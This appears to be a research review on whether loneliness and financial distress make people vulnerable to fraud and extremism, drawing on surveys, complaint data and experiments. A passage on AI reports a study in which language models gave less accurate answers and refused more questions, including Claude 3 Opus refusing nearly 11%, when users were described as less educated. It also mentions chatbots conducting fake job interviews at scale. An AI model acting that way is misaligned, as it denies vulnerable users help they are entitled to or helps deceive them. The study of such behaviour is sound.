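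Three-quarters of the Kyoto frauds began with a phone call, and people who stay at home are more likely to be there to answer, so the difference could reflect greater exposure to these calls. The fraud could also have caused the difference, because the victims described their habits afterwards and may have been going out less out of fear. Ueno and colleagues did not measure loneliness, so their victims may have been isolated without being lonely.

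### Vulnerability measured before the fraud

The Health and Retirement Study, a University of Michigan survey, re-interviews older Americans every two years, so researchers can see what people were like before they were defrauded. Peter Lichtenberg and colleagues used it in *Is Psychological Vulnerability Related to the Experience of Fraud in Older Adults?* (2013). Of 4,400 participants who completed a questionnaire in 2008, 4.5% said they had been defrauded in the previous five years. The rate was 14% among those with the most depression and the least fulfilled social needs, and 4.1% among the rest of the sample.

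The threefold difference cannot show the effect of loneliness alone, because the group was also defined by depression. It is still often quoted as a finding about loneliness, for instance in the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College's *Loneliest Seniors Vulnerable to Fraud*. According to the Center, the social questions covered whether people had someone to turn to, talk to and feel close to, and whether they felt appreciated and part of a group, which is closer to perceived support than to a count of friends.

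The depression scores came from 2002, before the frauds, but the researchers measured social needs in 2008, in the same period as they asked about past fraud. Some people's unmet social needs could therefore be a result of the fraud. A man who lost his savings in 2005 and then stopped seeing his friends out of shame could appear to have been lonely before the scam.

Judging from the published figures, the group also made up only a few per cent of the sample and included between a dozen and thirty of the roughly 200 victims, so more than four-fifths of the victims were outside it. A programme that protected only the most depressed and socially unfulfilled people would miss most of the fraud, even if it worked perfectly.

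In *Psychological and Functional Vulnerability Predicts Fraud Cases in Older Adults* (2016), Lichtenberg and colleagues addressed the order of events by counting only new frauds over the four years to 2012. These affected 4.3% of participants, and the most vulnerable people were more than twice as likely as others to be defrauded. Depression, younger age within the sample and more education predicted new fraud. The earlier study found a larger, threefold gap, perhaps partly because fraud had made some victims lonely, although the two studies defined vulnerability differently and the difference could also be due to chance.

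Other analyses of the same survey found little evidence that social isolation predicts fraud. *Financial Fraud Among Older Americans* (2020) tested whether risk factors measured in 2010 predicted fraud reported in 2016 among 1,220 people. Low social integration did not significantly predict either investment fraud or prize and lottery fraud. But the sample included only about 60 victims of investment fraud and 54 of prize and lottery fraud, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. *Exploring the Risks and Consequences of Elder Fraud Victimization* compared the 2008, 2010 and 2012 questionnaires and found no characteristic that reliably predicted fraud in all three. In the pooled data, depressed people reported fraud significantly more often.

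In these data, depression is thus more consistently linked to fraud than isolation is, and in two of the analyses it preceded the fraud. Depression is therefore a serious alternative explanation for the link between loneliness and fraud. This is also a reason to expect less from befriending schemes, since company may do little for someone whose judgement is impaired by depression.

### Vulnerability scores and actual fraud

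Fraud is rare enough that even a survey of several thousand people includes only a couple of hundred victims. Many researchers therefore measure vulnerability with a questionnaire, which gives every participant a score. How useful these results are for understanding fraud depends on how well the scores predict it.

Leguizamon and colleagues found some evidence that perceived financial vulnerability predicts later fraud. In their small follow-up sample, 12 of the 96 people with the highest scores on a six-item scale of perceived financial vulnerability later reported a new fraud, compared with 2 of the 103 with the lowest. The difference is large but uncertain, because it rests on only 14 victims. The characteristics they adjusted for did not include depression, which might have raised both the scores and the risk of fraud.

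Weissberger used a longer scale of the same family with 342 Israelis aged 60 or over. Lonelier people had higher vulnerability scores, but the link was weaker among those who felt well supported. Each additional point on a five-point loneliness scale was associated with 1.83 more points of vulnerability among people with little perceived support, compared with 0.92 among those with a lot. This difference grew with age, and among the oldest participants with high support, loneliness was not significantly associated with vulnerability.

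Here the quality of relationships seems to matter, whereas frequency of contact did not in the American mail survey. People can agree that "I can count on my friends when things go wrong" without speaking to them every day. However, the interaction explained only 1.4% of the variation in scores. Research assistants also recruited participants through personal contacts, which tends to leave out the most isolated people.

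The scale itself is a bigger problem. On one question, people rate how likely it is that someone currently intends to take or spend their money without their consent. If Cacioppo and Hawkley are right that loneliness makes people more alert to social threats, lonely people will give higher ratings even when nobody intends to do this. Other questions concern strain in relationships, which is closely related to loneliness. Some of the association may therefore come from overlap between the two questionnaires. The scale also covers exploitation in general, and Weissberger notes that the culprit is most often a relative or someone else the victim knows. A person's ability to resist exploitation by strangers could be quite different.

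The University of Southern California study *Interpersonal dysfunction predicts subsequent financial exploitation vulnerability* (Lim, Mosqueda and colleagues, 2022) had only 26 participants, all aged 50 or over, who answered questions 13 times in six months. When someone reported more loneliness or trouble with other people than was usual for them, their score for vulnerability to financial exploitation tended to be higher two weeks later.

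This design compares each person with themselves, so lasting differences between people, such as education or a long history of depression, cannot produce the result. A passing illness or a bad month still could. In *Social dissatisfaction predicts vulnerability to financial exploitation in older adults*, the university's account of the study, Abrams reports that the vulnerability questions included how confident people felt about big financial decisions and how often someone had talked them into spending or donating money. A quarrel could easily lower a person's confidence without making them pay a scammer. Duke Han, the senior author, said the team planned a further study of actual exploitation.

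Lim and colleagues also tested the reverse, whether vulnerability predicted later interpersonal trouble, and found no significant effect (p = .10). The sample had only 26 people, so this result does little to rule out reverse causation.

A larger study compared scam susceptibility scores with reported fraud in the same people, and the results for the two differed. *Contextual and Social Predictors of Scam Susceptibility and Fraud Victimization* (Sur, DeLiema and Brown, 2021) used data on 1,272 people aged 65 or over in the Rush Memory and Aging Project, a Chicago cohort whose members had no known dementia when they joined. Every year, participants rated statements about their habits, such as usually hearing telemarketers out, and reported any fraud they had experienced in the past year. About a quarter reported fraud at least once during the study.

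Sur and colleagues then simulated the effects of reducing loneliness and improving psychological well-being. They fitted a statistical model to the yearly data, set a variable such as loneliness to a chosen level for every participant in every year, and compared the predicted outcomes with those predicted when nothing changed. Holding loneliness at its lowest level for seven years reduced the average predicted susceptibility score by 6.34%. Holding it at the second or third level of the five-point scale made no significant difference. Keeping psychological well-being at its maximum reduced the score by 11.19%, and doing both reduced it by 16.71%. The reductions were larger for people without a partner.

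Average susceptibility was about 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, so the 6.34% reduction is less than a fifth of a point. Even that reduction would require every participant to stop being lonely entirely, which no real programme would achieve. Nobody in the study received any help, so the simulation shows the effect of reducing loneliness only if the model has accounted for every other difference between lonely people and everyone else.

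When the simulation kept social support at its highest level, the average chance of reporting fraud rose rather than fell. People with supportive friends may be more willing to admit they were defrauded, or more likely to realise it. They may also meet more people who want their money. Until researchers can separate these explanations, a lower susceptibility score is weak evidence that companionship will prevent fraud.

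### Frauds that promise company and frauds that threaten

If lonely people fall for scams because they want company, loneliness should predict falling for romance scams better than it predicts falling for false demands for unpaid tax. DeLiema and colleagues could not test this because they combined five kinds of scam into one measure, and all five promise something or appeal to affection or generosity. They call for research on scams that rely on fear.

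*Who Is Next?* found in Japanese data that each step up the loneliness scale was associated with 17% higher odds of falling victim to fictitious billing fraud, in which the criminal demands payment of an invented debt, often with a threat of legal action. The odds were 33% higher for loan guarantee fraud, in which the victim pays fees for a loan that never comes. They were 21% higher for refund fraud, but that estimate is less certain.

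None of these frauds offers companionship, so a wish for company cannot be the whole explanation. Lonely people might give in to pressure more readily, have nobody to ask whether a bill is genuine, or be depressed. The survey also counted people who lost nothing, so lonely people might just notice or remember more attempts. Loneliness could still matter more in romance fraud, which the survey did not include.

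Other characteristics of victims vary with the type of fraud. In *Financial Fraud Among Older Americans*, depression predicted prize and lottery fraud, while greater non-housing wealth predicted investment fraud. A single question about all types of fraud can hide such differences. In the Kyoto study, for example, nearly half of the criminals had posed as officials of public institutions, so its results are better evidence about obedience to authority, and about who is at home to answer the phone, than about the appeal of a new friend.

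### Prevalence and romance-scam losses

Leguizamon and colleagues found that the share of older Americans in the Health and Retirement Study who said they had been a victim of fraud in the past five years rose from 5.0% in 2008 to 10.2% in 2022. The question did not define fraud, so some people may have counted attempts that failed. The five years before the 2022 survey included the pandemic, when many people were cut off from others, but the survey cannot show whether isolation contributed to the rise.

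The main American sources on money lost to romance scams are complaints to the authorities. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, puts losses from confidence and romance fraud at $929 million in 2025. People aged 60 and over accounted for $584 million of that, according to Techlicious.

| Type of crime, 2025 | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
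|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence and romance | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million | $24,600 |
| Extortion | 89,129 | $122 million | $1,400 |
| Investment | 72,984 | $8,649 million | $118,500 |

Frauds built on a relationship cost more per complaint than those built on threats, perhaps because the criminal has weeks to keep asking for money. The romance figure also leaves out much of the harm. In a romance-baiting scam, the criminal builds an intimate relationship and then steers the victim into a fake investment, so the loss may be recorded as investment fraud. The FBI counts $7.2 billion of cryptocurrency investment fraud, which it says typically begins through dating apps, text messages, social media or advertisements. It does not report how much of that money was lost after a romance.

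The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, reports that romance-scam losses rose by 22% in 2025 to "$1.48 million". This must be a misprint for billion, since Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion* cites FTC data showing losses of more than $1.16 billion in the first nine months. The FTC also gives a loss of $2,020 per person, which looks like a median. Dividing the nine-month losses by the 55,604 complaints gives an average of about $21,000. The typical victim therefore loses about $2,000, while a minority lose much more.

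The FBI and FTC totals should not be added together, because the same case can appear in both. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* explains that the FTC's database draws on nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies. An FTC official told the newspaper that reported losses are only a fraction of the real ones. Romance victims have particular reasons not to report, since complaining means admitting that the relationship was false, and some still believe in it. A rise in complaints can also mean that more victims have come forward. Complaints marked as involving AI accounted for only about $19 million of the FBI's romance losses, according to Security Point Break (2026), but victims often cannot tell whether a scammer used AI.

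Neither agency's figures include how lonely the victims were, so they cannot be used to tell whether lonely people suffer a disproportionate share of the losses. The figures do cover younger victims, whom the research on older people misses. In sextortion, someone who seems interested in a relationship obtains intimate pictures and then threatens to publish them. The FBI received more than 75,000 reports of sextortion in 2025, and people in their twenties filed 22,061 of them, more than any other age group.

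## Evidence on economic distress

Several large fraud surveys record income, savings or debt, which helps researchers tell whether poorer people encounter fraud more often, believe it more readily, or suffer more from the same loss. The results depend heavily on how each survey measures economic distress.

### Income, savings and debt

In the survey of known mail-fraud victims, DeLiema and colleagues found that financially fragile respondents, 36% of the sample, reported 30% more incidents in a year than people who could find $2,000 within a month (95% confidence interval: 5% to 61% more). Income and education made no detectable difference. Respondents with household incomes under $50,000 reported 13% fewer incidents than those with higher incomes, but the interval ran from 32% fewer to 11% more.

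Income is a poor measure of older people's resources, since a retired person with a small pension may have plenty of savings. More than a quarter of respondents also withheld their income or skipped the question. Because the regression controlled for fragility, any risk that low income creates by leaving people without savings is attributed to fragility rather than to income.

Respondents described their finances after a year of repeated payments to scammers, so the fraud may have caused their financial fragility by emptying their savings.

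For the general population, the Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026) shows almost no difference in fraud between income groups when all types of fraud are combined. A difference appears when credit card fraud is separated from other types.

| Family income | Any financial fraud | Credit card fraud | Other fraud | Median loss, other fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
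| Under $50,000 | 19% | 13% | 10% | $400 |
| $50,000 to $99,999 | 21% | 16% | 8% | $400 |
| $100,000 or more | 21% | 17% | 7% | $600 |

Richer people own more credit cards, and card companies usually cover the losses from fraud. Poorer people experience more of the fraud that victims pay for themselves. However, "other fraud" includes thefts that involve no persuasion, such as purchases with a stolen debit card number.

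Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) comes closer to measuring persuasion because it surveyed 5,173 American adults about scams that had deceived them. Six per cent said a scammer had deceived them in 2025, and the rate was higher among people with lower incomes. Ash (2026), in *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health*, reports a rate of 7% among adults without a bachelor's degree and 4% among those with one.

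Routh and Toh (2025), in *How Do Consumers’ Fraud Experiences Vary with Their Financial Vulnerability?*, sorted people by savings instead of income, using the previous year's Federal Reserve survey. They called people financially vulnerable if they could not pay a $400 emergency expense with cash or its equivalent, and resilient if they could also live for three months without their income. Of all vulnerable people, 4.6% had lost money to fraud other than credit card fraud and had not recovered all of it, compared with 1.6% of resilient people.

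That ratio of 2.9 combines two differences. Vulnerable people were about 1.6 times as likely as resilient people to experience such fraud (11.0% against 7.0%), and vulnerable victims were about 1.8 times as likely as resilient victims to end up with an unrecovered loss. The second difference is larger, even though vulnerable victims spent more time trying to recover their money. About 22% of them spent 40 hours or more, twice the share among resilient victims.

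Routh and Toh suggest that the type of fraud may explain the poor recovery. American rules limit a customer's liability when a thief moves money without permission, but banks usually don't have to refund a payment that the customer made. If vulnerable people more often make the payment themselves, that would suggest they are more susceptible to deception. They may also know less about how to claim, or be treated worse by their banks. The survey cannot distinguish these explanations, and some people may have become vulnerable because of the fraud.

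The evidence on debt comes mainly from the FTC. Anderson (2016), in *Mass-Market Consumer Fraud*, reports that in the agency's 2011 survey, people with more debt than they could comfortably handle were more likely to have been victims of fraud. So were people who had recently been through a serious event such as a divorce, a death in the family or the loss of a job. The survey grouped these events together, so there is no separate estimate for job loss.

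The FTC's 2017 survey, in which 15.9% of respondents were victims, again linked fraud to high debt. Fraud was also more common among people who expected their incomes to rise substantially in the next few years. These people may have been optimists who take more risks, and a few may have been counting on money that a fraudster had promised them.

None of these surveys measured distress before the fraud. Leguizamon and colleagues measured income and education in 2018, and neither predicted fraud reported in 2022, but the study included only 19 victims and could have missed a considerable effect.

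It is harder to tell whether criminals contact poorer people more often, because most surveys count victims rather than attempts. According to Gallup, 41% of American adults encounter an attempted scam at least once a day. When attempts are that common, how many a person receives may matter less than whether any of them offers something they need.

### Frauds that offer relief and frauds that need wealth

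Some frauds target people who are short of money. A fake employer charges for training or equipment, or asks for bank details to set up a salary payment. A fake grant office wants a fee before it releases government money. A debt-relief fraudster takes payment to negotiate with creditors but never does. *Who Is Next?* describes loan guarantee fraud, in which the criminal promises approval, waives the usual demands for collateral or a good credit record, presses for a quick decision and collects a fee in advance. This offer is of little use to anyone who can borrow from a bank. Some of these criminals already know that the target has applied for a loan.

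DeLiema and colleagues cite an earlier study that linked financial fragility to losing money in "opportunity-based" scams, which included fake jobs, grants, loans, lotteries and investments. An issue brief by Marguerite DeLiema for the FINRA Foundation, which funds research on investor protection, studied 1,375 people who had reported scams in the United States and Canada. It found that opportunity-based scams had different risk factors from threats, fake purchases and phishing.

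Large investment frauds require victims who have money to invest. Anderson describes a FINRA Foundation survey of people over 40 in which the chance of having lost a substantial amount to such fraud was highest at incomes between $75,000 and $100,000 and lowest below $25,000. It also rose with education. The wording explains part of this pattern, since people with little money cannot lose a substantial amount.

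A study that combines all types of fraud can therefore find that wealth raises risk, lowers it or makes no difference. Suppose that 4% of poor people and 1% of rich people lose money to fake jobs and loans, while 1% of poor people and 4% of rich people lose money to fake investments. If nobody falls for both, the total is 5% in each group, and wealth appears irrelevant even though it strongly affects the risk of each type of fraud.

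Raval and Rosenbaum, in *The Cyclicality of Fraud*, found a similar split when they compared consumer complaints with employment in American metropolitan areas over time. When local employment fell by 1%, complaints about investments fell by about 2.8% and complaints about debt collection rose by about 5.6%. Total fraud complaints barely changed. Complaints about small losses became more common as employment fell, and complaints about large losses became less common.

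This design largely rules out fraud as the cause of the distress, because a few defrauded residents do not reduce a city's employment. But it tracks areas, not individuals, so the people who complained may not be the ones who lost their jobs. Complaints about debt collection also include harassment by real collectors. The analysis assumes that victims are equally willing to complain when the economy is good and when it is bad.

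Differences in reporting may also explain why some studies find more fraud among educated people. *Financial Fraud Among Older Americans* (DeLiema, Deevy and colleagues, 2018) found that better-educated people in pooled Health and Retirement Study data reported more fraud, perhaps partly because they recognised it more often. Victims had less non-housing wealth than other people, possibly because they had lost it to the fraud. However, greater wealth beforehand predicted investment fraud in the same paper.

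Official complaint totals probably undercount poorer victims too. Raval (2019), in *Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?*, found more complaints per person in richer and better-educated communities. Apart from credit card fraud, the Gallup and Federal Reserve surveys give little reason to think these communities experience more fraud.

### Job scams and the use of AI

The FTC received more than 105,000 reports of job scams in 2024, nearly three times as many as in 2020 (FTC, 2025). Reported losses to job and employment-agency scams rose from $90 million to $501 million over the same period, according to another FTC release. Merritt (2025), in *FTC data confirms job offer text scams are 4 times more common*, cites almost $300 million in reported losses for the first half of 2025, when reports of online job scams were 19% higher than a year earlier.

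The FBI's figures for employment scams also rose. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *Online Job Scams Remain One of the Most Reported Scams* cites 20,044 victims and losses of more than $264 million for 2024. In 2025 the FBI received 24,688 complaints, and losses reached $362.9 million, an average of about $14,700 per complaint. Most victims probably lose far less, since the Daily Herald reports a median loss of $1,000 in a study by the Better Business Bureau. That study also found that reports of employment scams doubled in 2025.

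By contrast, reports of online job scams to the Identity Theft Resource Center's contact centre fell by 33% in 2025, although they remained 37% above the 2023 level. A single organisation's count is weak evidence of a trend, but the FTC and the FBI both recorded more reports and larger losses. The growth need not mean that more people are desperate for work, because criminals can now send job offers by text very cheaply. Text messages accounted for half of the Better Business Bureau's job-scam reports. More than 600 reports involved "task" scams, in which victims typically do simple online jobs, see fake earnings build up, and then must deposit their own money to withdraw them.

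AI's role is much less clear. The FBI counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time in 2025, recording 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* attributes $632 million of those losses to investment scams. Most of the recorded losses therefore come from a type of fraud that tends to target people with money, but the dollar total is weak evidence of how many poorer people AI has helped to deceive. The FBI also lists employment scams among the frauds that use AI, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. In the Gallup survey, 12% of scams of all kinds involved AI or a deepfake, as far as the victims could tell.

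One of Gallup's interviewees shows why victims might not notice. She applied for a freelance job on a professional networking site after checking the company's website and its employees' profiles. The interview took place entirely in writing on Microsoft Teams, so she never saw or spoke to the interviewer. A person may well have conducted it, but a current chatbot could interview thousands of applicants this way at once. Criminals who pay people to hold conversations have reason to drop targets with little money. Automation weakens that reason, so it could make such targets worth deceiving.

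### Whether money worries use up attention

People short of money may be easier to deceive because they need what the fraudster offers. Routh and Toh mention that financial worries may also take up attention and make people less likely to notice the signs of a scam. This is the scarcity hypothesis, and its best-known test is *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function* (2013), by Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues.

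In one experiment, about a hundred shoppers at a New Jersey mall considered how they would pay for a car repair costing either $150 or $1,500, then took tests of reasoning and self-control. Poorer and richer shoppers did about equally well when the repair cost $150, but poorer shoppers did worse when it cost $1,500. A second study in the same paper tested 464 sugar cane farmers in India before and after the harvest. They did worse before it, when they were short of money, than after it.

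The shopping experiment relies on an interaction between income and the price of the repair, and a hundred people is a small sample for detecting one. In a comment, Jelte Wicherts and Annemarie Scholten objected that the paper had split shoppers into "rich" and "poor" instead of using their actual incomes. When they used actual incomes, the results no longer supported the claim. They also thought that some tests were too easy to show differences among richer participants. Mani and colleagues replied that the interaction held across their experiments taken together, even with actual incomes.

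Later tests have given mixed results. Leandro Carvalho, Stephan Meier and Stephanie Wang (2016) randomly assigned low-income Americans to take a survey shortly before or shortly after payday. Those surveyed before payday had less money but did no worse on cognitive tests. However, waiting a few days for an expected wage may be too mild a form of scarcity to show an effect. In 2021, Michael O'Donnell and colleagues repeated 20 studies from the wider literature on scarcity, and some findings clearly replicated while others clearly did not. Supreet Kaur and colleagues found more support in an experiment with piece-rate workers in India. Workers who received part of their wages early produced more and made fewer careless mistakes.

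The hypothesis remains plausible, but none of these studies measured whether anyone fell for a scam. Experiments that show everyone the same dubious offer come closer to measuring this. In one by Stacey Wood and colleagues, 291 adults read a prize letter that asked for a low, medium or high "activation fee". Higher fees made people less willing to respond, but about a quarter were still willing. Across the team's studies, people who had less education or who thought the offer more valuable were at greater risk.

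Anderson showed an internet panel mock advertisements for a job, a weight-loss product and a holiday, some with outrageous claims and others with plausible ones. People who were overconfident, willing to take risks or inclined to answer without reflection were more likely to believe the outrageous advertisements or want to buy. This fits a loss of attention, but these could equally be lasting traits. Many of the same characteristics affected how people judged the plausible advertisements. A general readiness to buy can therefore look like susceptibility to fraud unless a study includes honest offers for comparison.

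### How AI systems treat less educated users

Experiments on persuasion by AI could answer the question more directly, but they seldom isolate economic distress. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) gave the model its opponents' education and employment status, along with four other characteristics, before some debates. Its main result is how much all this information together helped GPT-4 persuade people, which does not show whether unemployed or less educated people were easier to persuade.

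There is better evidence that chatbots may give less educated people worse answers. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Elinor Poole-Dayan, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara asked three models factual questions, preceded by short biographies that varied the supposed user's education, command of English and country. The models tended to be less accurate when the biography described someone with less education or weaker English. One model, Claude 3 Opus, refused nearly 11% of questions when the supposed user was a less educated, non-native English speaker, compared with 3.6% without a biography.

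The experiment varied only the biography, so differences in how people phrase their questions cannot explain the gap. But the users were invented, and most people do not begin by describing their schooling. The models are also several generations old, so the size of the gap today is uncertain. The study measured education, not income or debt.

A worse answer matters more to someone who has no other source of advice. A person who cannot afford a lawyer or a financial adviser might ask a chatbot whether a debt-relief contract is genuine, and have nobody to correct a mistake. It is unclear how often poorer people use chatbots because they cannot afford professional advice. They may use AI less at work, since Americans with graduate degrees were more than four times as likely to use generative AI in their jobs as those with a high school diploma, according to The Washington Times (2026). But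 use at work is a poor guide to what people ask at home about a debt or an eviction.

### The same loss in two households

Suppose two households each take home $3,000 a month, pay $2,000 in rent and bills, and spend the remaining $1,000 on food, fuel and other needs. One has $10,000 in savings and the other has $100. Just after paying the rent, each sends $1,000 to a fake employer for "equipment".

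The first household takes $1,000 from its savings and lives as before. The second has $100 left for the month, so it borrows $900 from a payday lender that charges $15 per $100 every two weeks, or $135 each time. If the household repays the loan from a tax refund after eight weeks, the fees come to 4 × $135 = $540.

| Invented figures | With savings | Without savings |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to the scammer | $1,000 | $1,000 |
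| Loan fees | $0 | $540 |
| Total cost | $1,000 | $1,540 |
| Money for food and fuel during the loan | $1,000 a month | About $730 a month |

The second household loses about 50% more and must cut spending on necessities by more than a quarter for two months. A survey that recorded only income would put both households in the same group. The second household is also now in debt, which makes offers of cheap loans and debt relief more tempting.

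Many real households resemble the second one. The Federal Reserve found that 61% of adults with family incomes under $50,000 could not cover a $500 emergency from savings, and 40% could not cover $100. The median fraud loss in this group was $400, or at least 0.8% of a year's income. Among people with incomes of $100,000 or more, the median loss was $600, or at most 0.6% of a year's income. Young adults also often have few assets, and the Aspen Institute's *A Pervasive Threat* (2025) notes that a loss can leave them unable to pay for everyday expenses.

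Victims' own accounts fit this pattern. In the Gallup survey, 58% of affected households with incomes under $80,000 described the scam as a moderate or severe financial hardship, compared with 46% of all affected households. Even among households that recovered all their money, 38% reported moderate or severe hardship. One woman living pay cheque to pay cheque got her money back within three days, but told Gallup that "three days can mean a tank of gas to get to work".

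## Evidence from research on extremism

Like fraudsters, extremist recruiters often offer people something they lack, but recruiters usually want loyalty more than money. Research on extremist recruitment includes experimental evidence, which surveys of fraud victims cannot supply. Psychologists have socially excluded randomly chosen participants and then had an extreme group approach them. This resembles what could happen when a rejected person turns to a manipulative chatbot. The experiments measure attitudes and intentions because no ethical experiment could measure violence.

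### Exclusion and openness to extreme groups

In *Marginalized Individuals and Extremism*, Hales and Williams (2018) ran two experiments with Cyberball. In one, excluded players were more willing than included players to attend a meeting of a campus group that used legal but extreme methods, such as blockades, to campaign for lower tuition fees. In the other, excluded players were more open to joining a gang. But students can easily like the cause of lower fees, and the experimenters described the gang partly as people who spend a lot of time together and share a strong identity. The participants may have wanted company more than extremism.

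An earlier thesis by Hales, *Ostracism and Interest in Extreme Groups* (2014), supports that reading. In a survey, people who often experienced ostracism were more interested in the Westboro Baptist Church, an American congregation known for its anti-gay protests, but also in Mormonism, Scientology and Alcoholics Anonymous. In an experiment, exclusion made participants more willing to attend an extreme group's meeting after a recruitment attempt. When Hales tried to replicate this without personal contact, exclusion made no difference. That null result could be chance, but it fits the idea that excluded people respond to someone who offers a realistic prospect of acceptance.

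Renström, Bäck and Knapton (2020), in *Exploring a pathway to radicalization*, included an offer of acceptance in their experiments. In the first two, with 104 and 308 participants, each excluded person received a single "like" on an imitation social network. The user who appeared to have given it then asked them about his political group, whose events had sometimes ended in violence. A third study, of 1,041 people, used Cyberball, and a fourth, of 40, staged a real-life rejection. In all four, exclusion drew people towards the extreme group if they were sensitive to rejection, meaning that they anxiously expect it, notice it quickly and overreact to it. Only the smallest study found an effect of exclusion on participants as a whole.

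Fraud research mostly lacks moderation results like this one, but the moderator here was rejection sensitivity, not loneliness, and a popular person can be very sensitive to rejection. The political groups' views matched the participants' own leanings, so the studies show sympathisers moving towards a more extreme group rather than opponents changing sides. Bäck, Bäck and colleagues (2018) found the same pattern among 71 people, using a radical left-wing group. After exclusion, participants high in rejection sensitivity adapted their opinions to those of the group that had welcomed them.

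A review by Pfundmair, Wood and colleagues (2024), *How social exclusion makes radicalism flourish*, describes people who react strongly to exclusion, including those with a high need to belong and those whose personal identity has merged with a group's. It also cites an experiment in which exclusion made people more willing to destroy property for the Animal Liberation Front, apparently because they had lost a sense of control. Comfort and friendship alone might not restore that sense of control.

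The review mentions one finding directly relevant to manipulation, that excluded people were more easily persuaded by a message whether its arguments were good or bad. Exclusion may have made them judge the arguments less carefully, or they may have agreed in order to please.

Most of these participants were students. *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism* (Pretus, Hamid et al., 2018) instead studied men whom recruiters might plausibly seek out. The researchers surveyed 535 young Muslim men of Moroccan origin in and around Barcelona. Of these, 267 said they would defend values that jihadist groups promote, for example by protesting violently or funding a militant group, and 38 of those 267 agreed to a brain scan.

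Half of the 38 men played Cyberball with players who excluded them, and half with players who included them. Before and after the game, each man rated from 1 to 7 how willing he was to fight and die for various values. The researchers called a value sacred if the man refused to give it up for material benefits, such as better economic conditions for his community. Before the game, the average rating was 4.69 for sacred values and 3.33 for nonsacred values. Exclusion raised the ratings for nonsacred values relative to sacred ones (p = .019, partial η² = .148). It did not significantly increase the number of values the men refused to give up.

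Nineteen men per group is a very small sample for estimating an interaction, so the estimate is probably too large. Because the other players had Spanish names and faces, exclusion may have felt like ethnic discrimination. The experiment suggests that exclusion can harden existing commitments, but it does not show that excluded men are easier to recruit, because nobody tried to recruit or persuade the men during the experiment.

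### Isolation beside other risk factors

Outside the laboratory, isolation is one of many possible explanations for radicalization. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021) pooled 127 studies covering more than 100 possible risk and protective factors. Psychological factors and known predictors of ordinary crime tended to have the largest links with radicalization, while sociodemographic characteristics tended to have the smallest.

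*An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions* (Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues, 2026) lists the 12 strongest correlates from that review for radical intentions, meaning a willingness to use violence for a cause. Neither loneliness nor social isolation is among them.

| Strongest correlates of radical intentions | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Identity fusion (personal and group identity have merged) | .52 |
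| Obsessive passion for a cause | .50 |
| Radical attitudes | .48 |
| Negative affect (unpleasant emotion) | .47 |
| Intention to engage in activism | .44 |
| Commitment to a cause | .43 |
| Anger | .40 |
| Belief in the group's superiority | .37 |
| Perceived discrimination | .37 |
| Moral neutralization (finding justifications for violence) | .36 |
| Belief that one's group is unfairly deprived | .36 |
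| Past activism | .33 |

Isolation could still contribute indirectly, for instance by making people angry or leading them to invest their whole identity in one group. Bélanger and colleagues tested 12 factors together among 10,407 people in 40 countries. Moral neutralization, obsessive passion and perceived discrimination were the most consistently linked to radical intentions, independently of the other factors. Perceived discrimination is a kind of exclusion, but people with large, close families can experience it too. Loneliness was not one of the 12 factors, so the study did not test it directly.

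Wood and Hales (2024), in *Basic Psychological Needs and Extremism*, pooled 75 samples with 30,082 participants and found no significant link between extremism and needs for relatedness, which include belonging (r = −.06, 95% confidence interval −.14 to .02). Across all the needs they studied, however, the result depended on how researchers had measured a need. People whose needs were less satisfied were slightly more extreme (|r| = .09), and so were people who strongly desired to have such needs met, with a larger correlation (r = .21).

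So wanting acceptance may matter more than lacking it. One question about the desire to belong was how easily a person's feelings are hurt when others do not accept them, which is close to rejection sensitivity. But the correlation of .21 covers several needs, including self-esteem and meaning, and only two of the 248 results in the analysis concerned actual behaviour.

The evidence on economic distress is also mixed. Wolfowicz and colleagues cite some studies that found many terrorists were poor and others that found many were middle class. In one comparison, 90% of Palestinian terrorists had worked full-time, versus 60% of the general population. Unemployment was more strongly linked to radical behaviour in European samples than elsewhere. These findings give little support to the general claim that poverty makes people open to extremism.

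Extremism can also cause isolation. Pfundmair and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants read about 40 people and said how likely they would be to ignore or exclude each one. They were especially willing to exclude members of groups that took extreme action, even for a good cause. Someone who joins such a group may therefore lose other friends and come to depend on the group. In a case study of Islamists, though, experiences of exclusion were more common early in radicalization than later, which suggests that exclusion sometimes comes first.

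*Regaining power*, a 2022 survey of people who opposed COVID-19 restrictions, also leaves the causal order unclear. It linked feeling excluded by the rules to intentions to fight them illegally and violently. Feeling excluded could have provoked those intentions, but people already determined to defy the rules may also have felt more excluded by them.

Friends and relatives can lead a person into extremism. Marc Sageman's 2004 study of jihadist networks found that most members had joined through existing friendships or family ties. Criminologists likewise count having delinquent friends among the main risk factors for crime. *Is radicalization a family issue?* (Zych and Nasaescu, 2022) looked for ways families raise the risk of radicalization as well as ways they lower it. Relatives can act as guardians only if they disapprove of what the person plans to do.

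### Loneliness and conspiracy beliefs

Conspiracy beliefs are far more common than political violence, so researchers can study them in ordinary population samples. *Loneliness trajectories over three decades are associated with conspiracist worldviews in midlife* (Bierwiaczonek, Fluit and colleagues, 2024) used data on 2,215 Norwegians who reported their loneliness up to five times between 1992, when they were 15 on average, and 2020, when they were 43.

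People who were one standard deviation lonelier in adolescence scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a measure of conspiracist worldview in 2020. A steeper rise in loneliness over the years also predicted a score 0.17 standard deviations higher. When the researchers took depression and anxiety into account, both figures were 0.11. Depression therefore does not seem to explain the whole link here, although it might in the fraud surveys.

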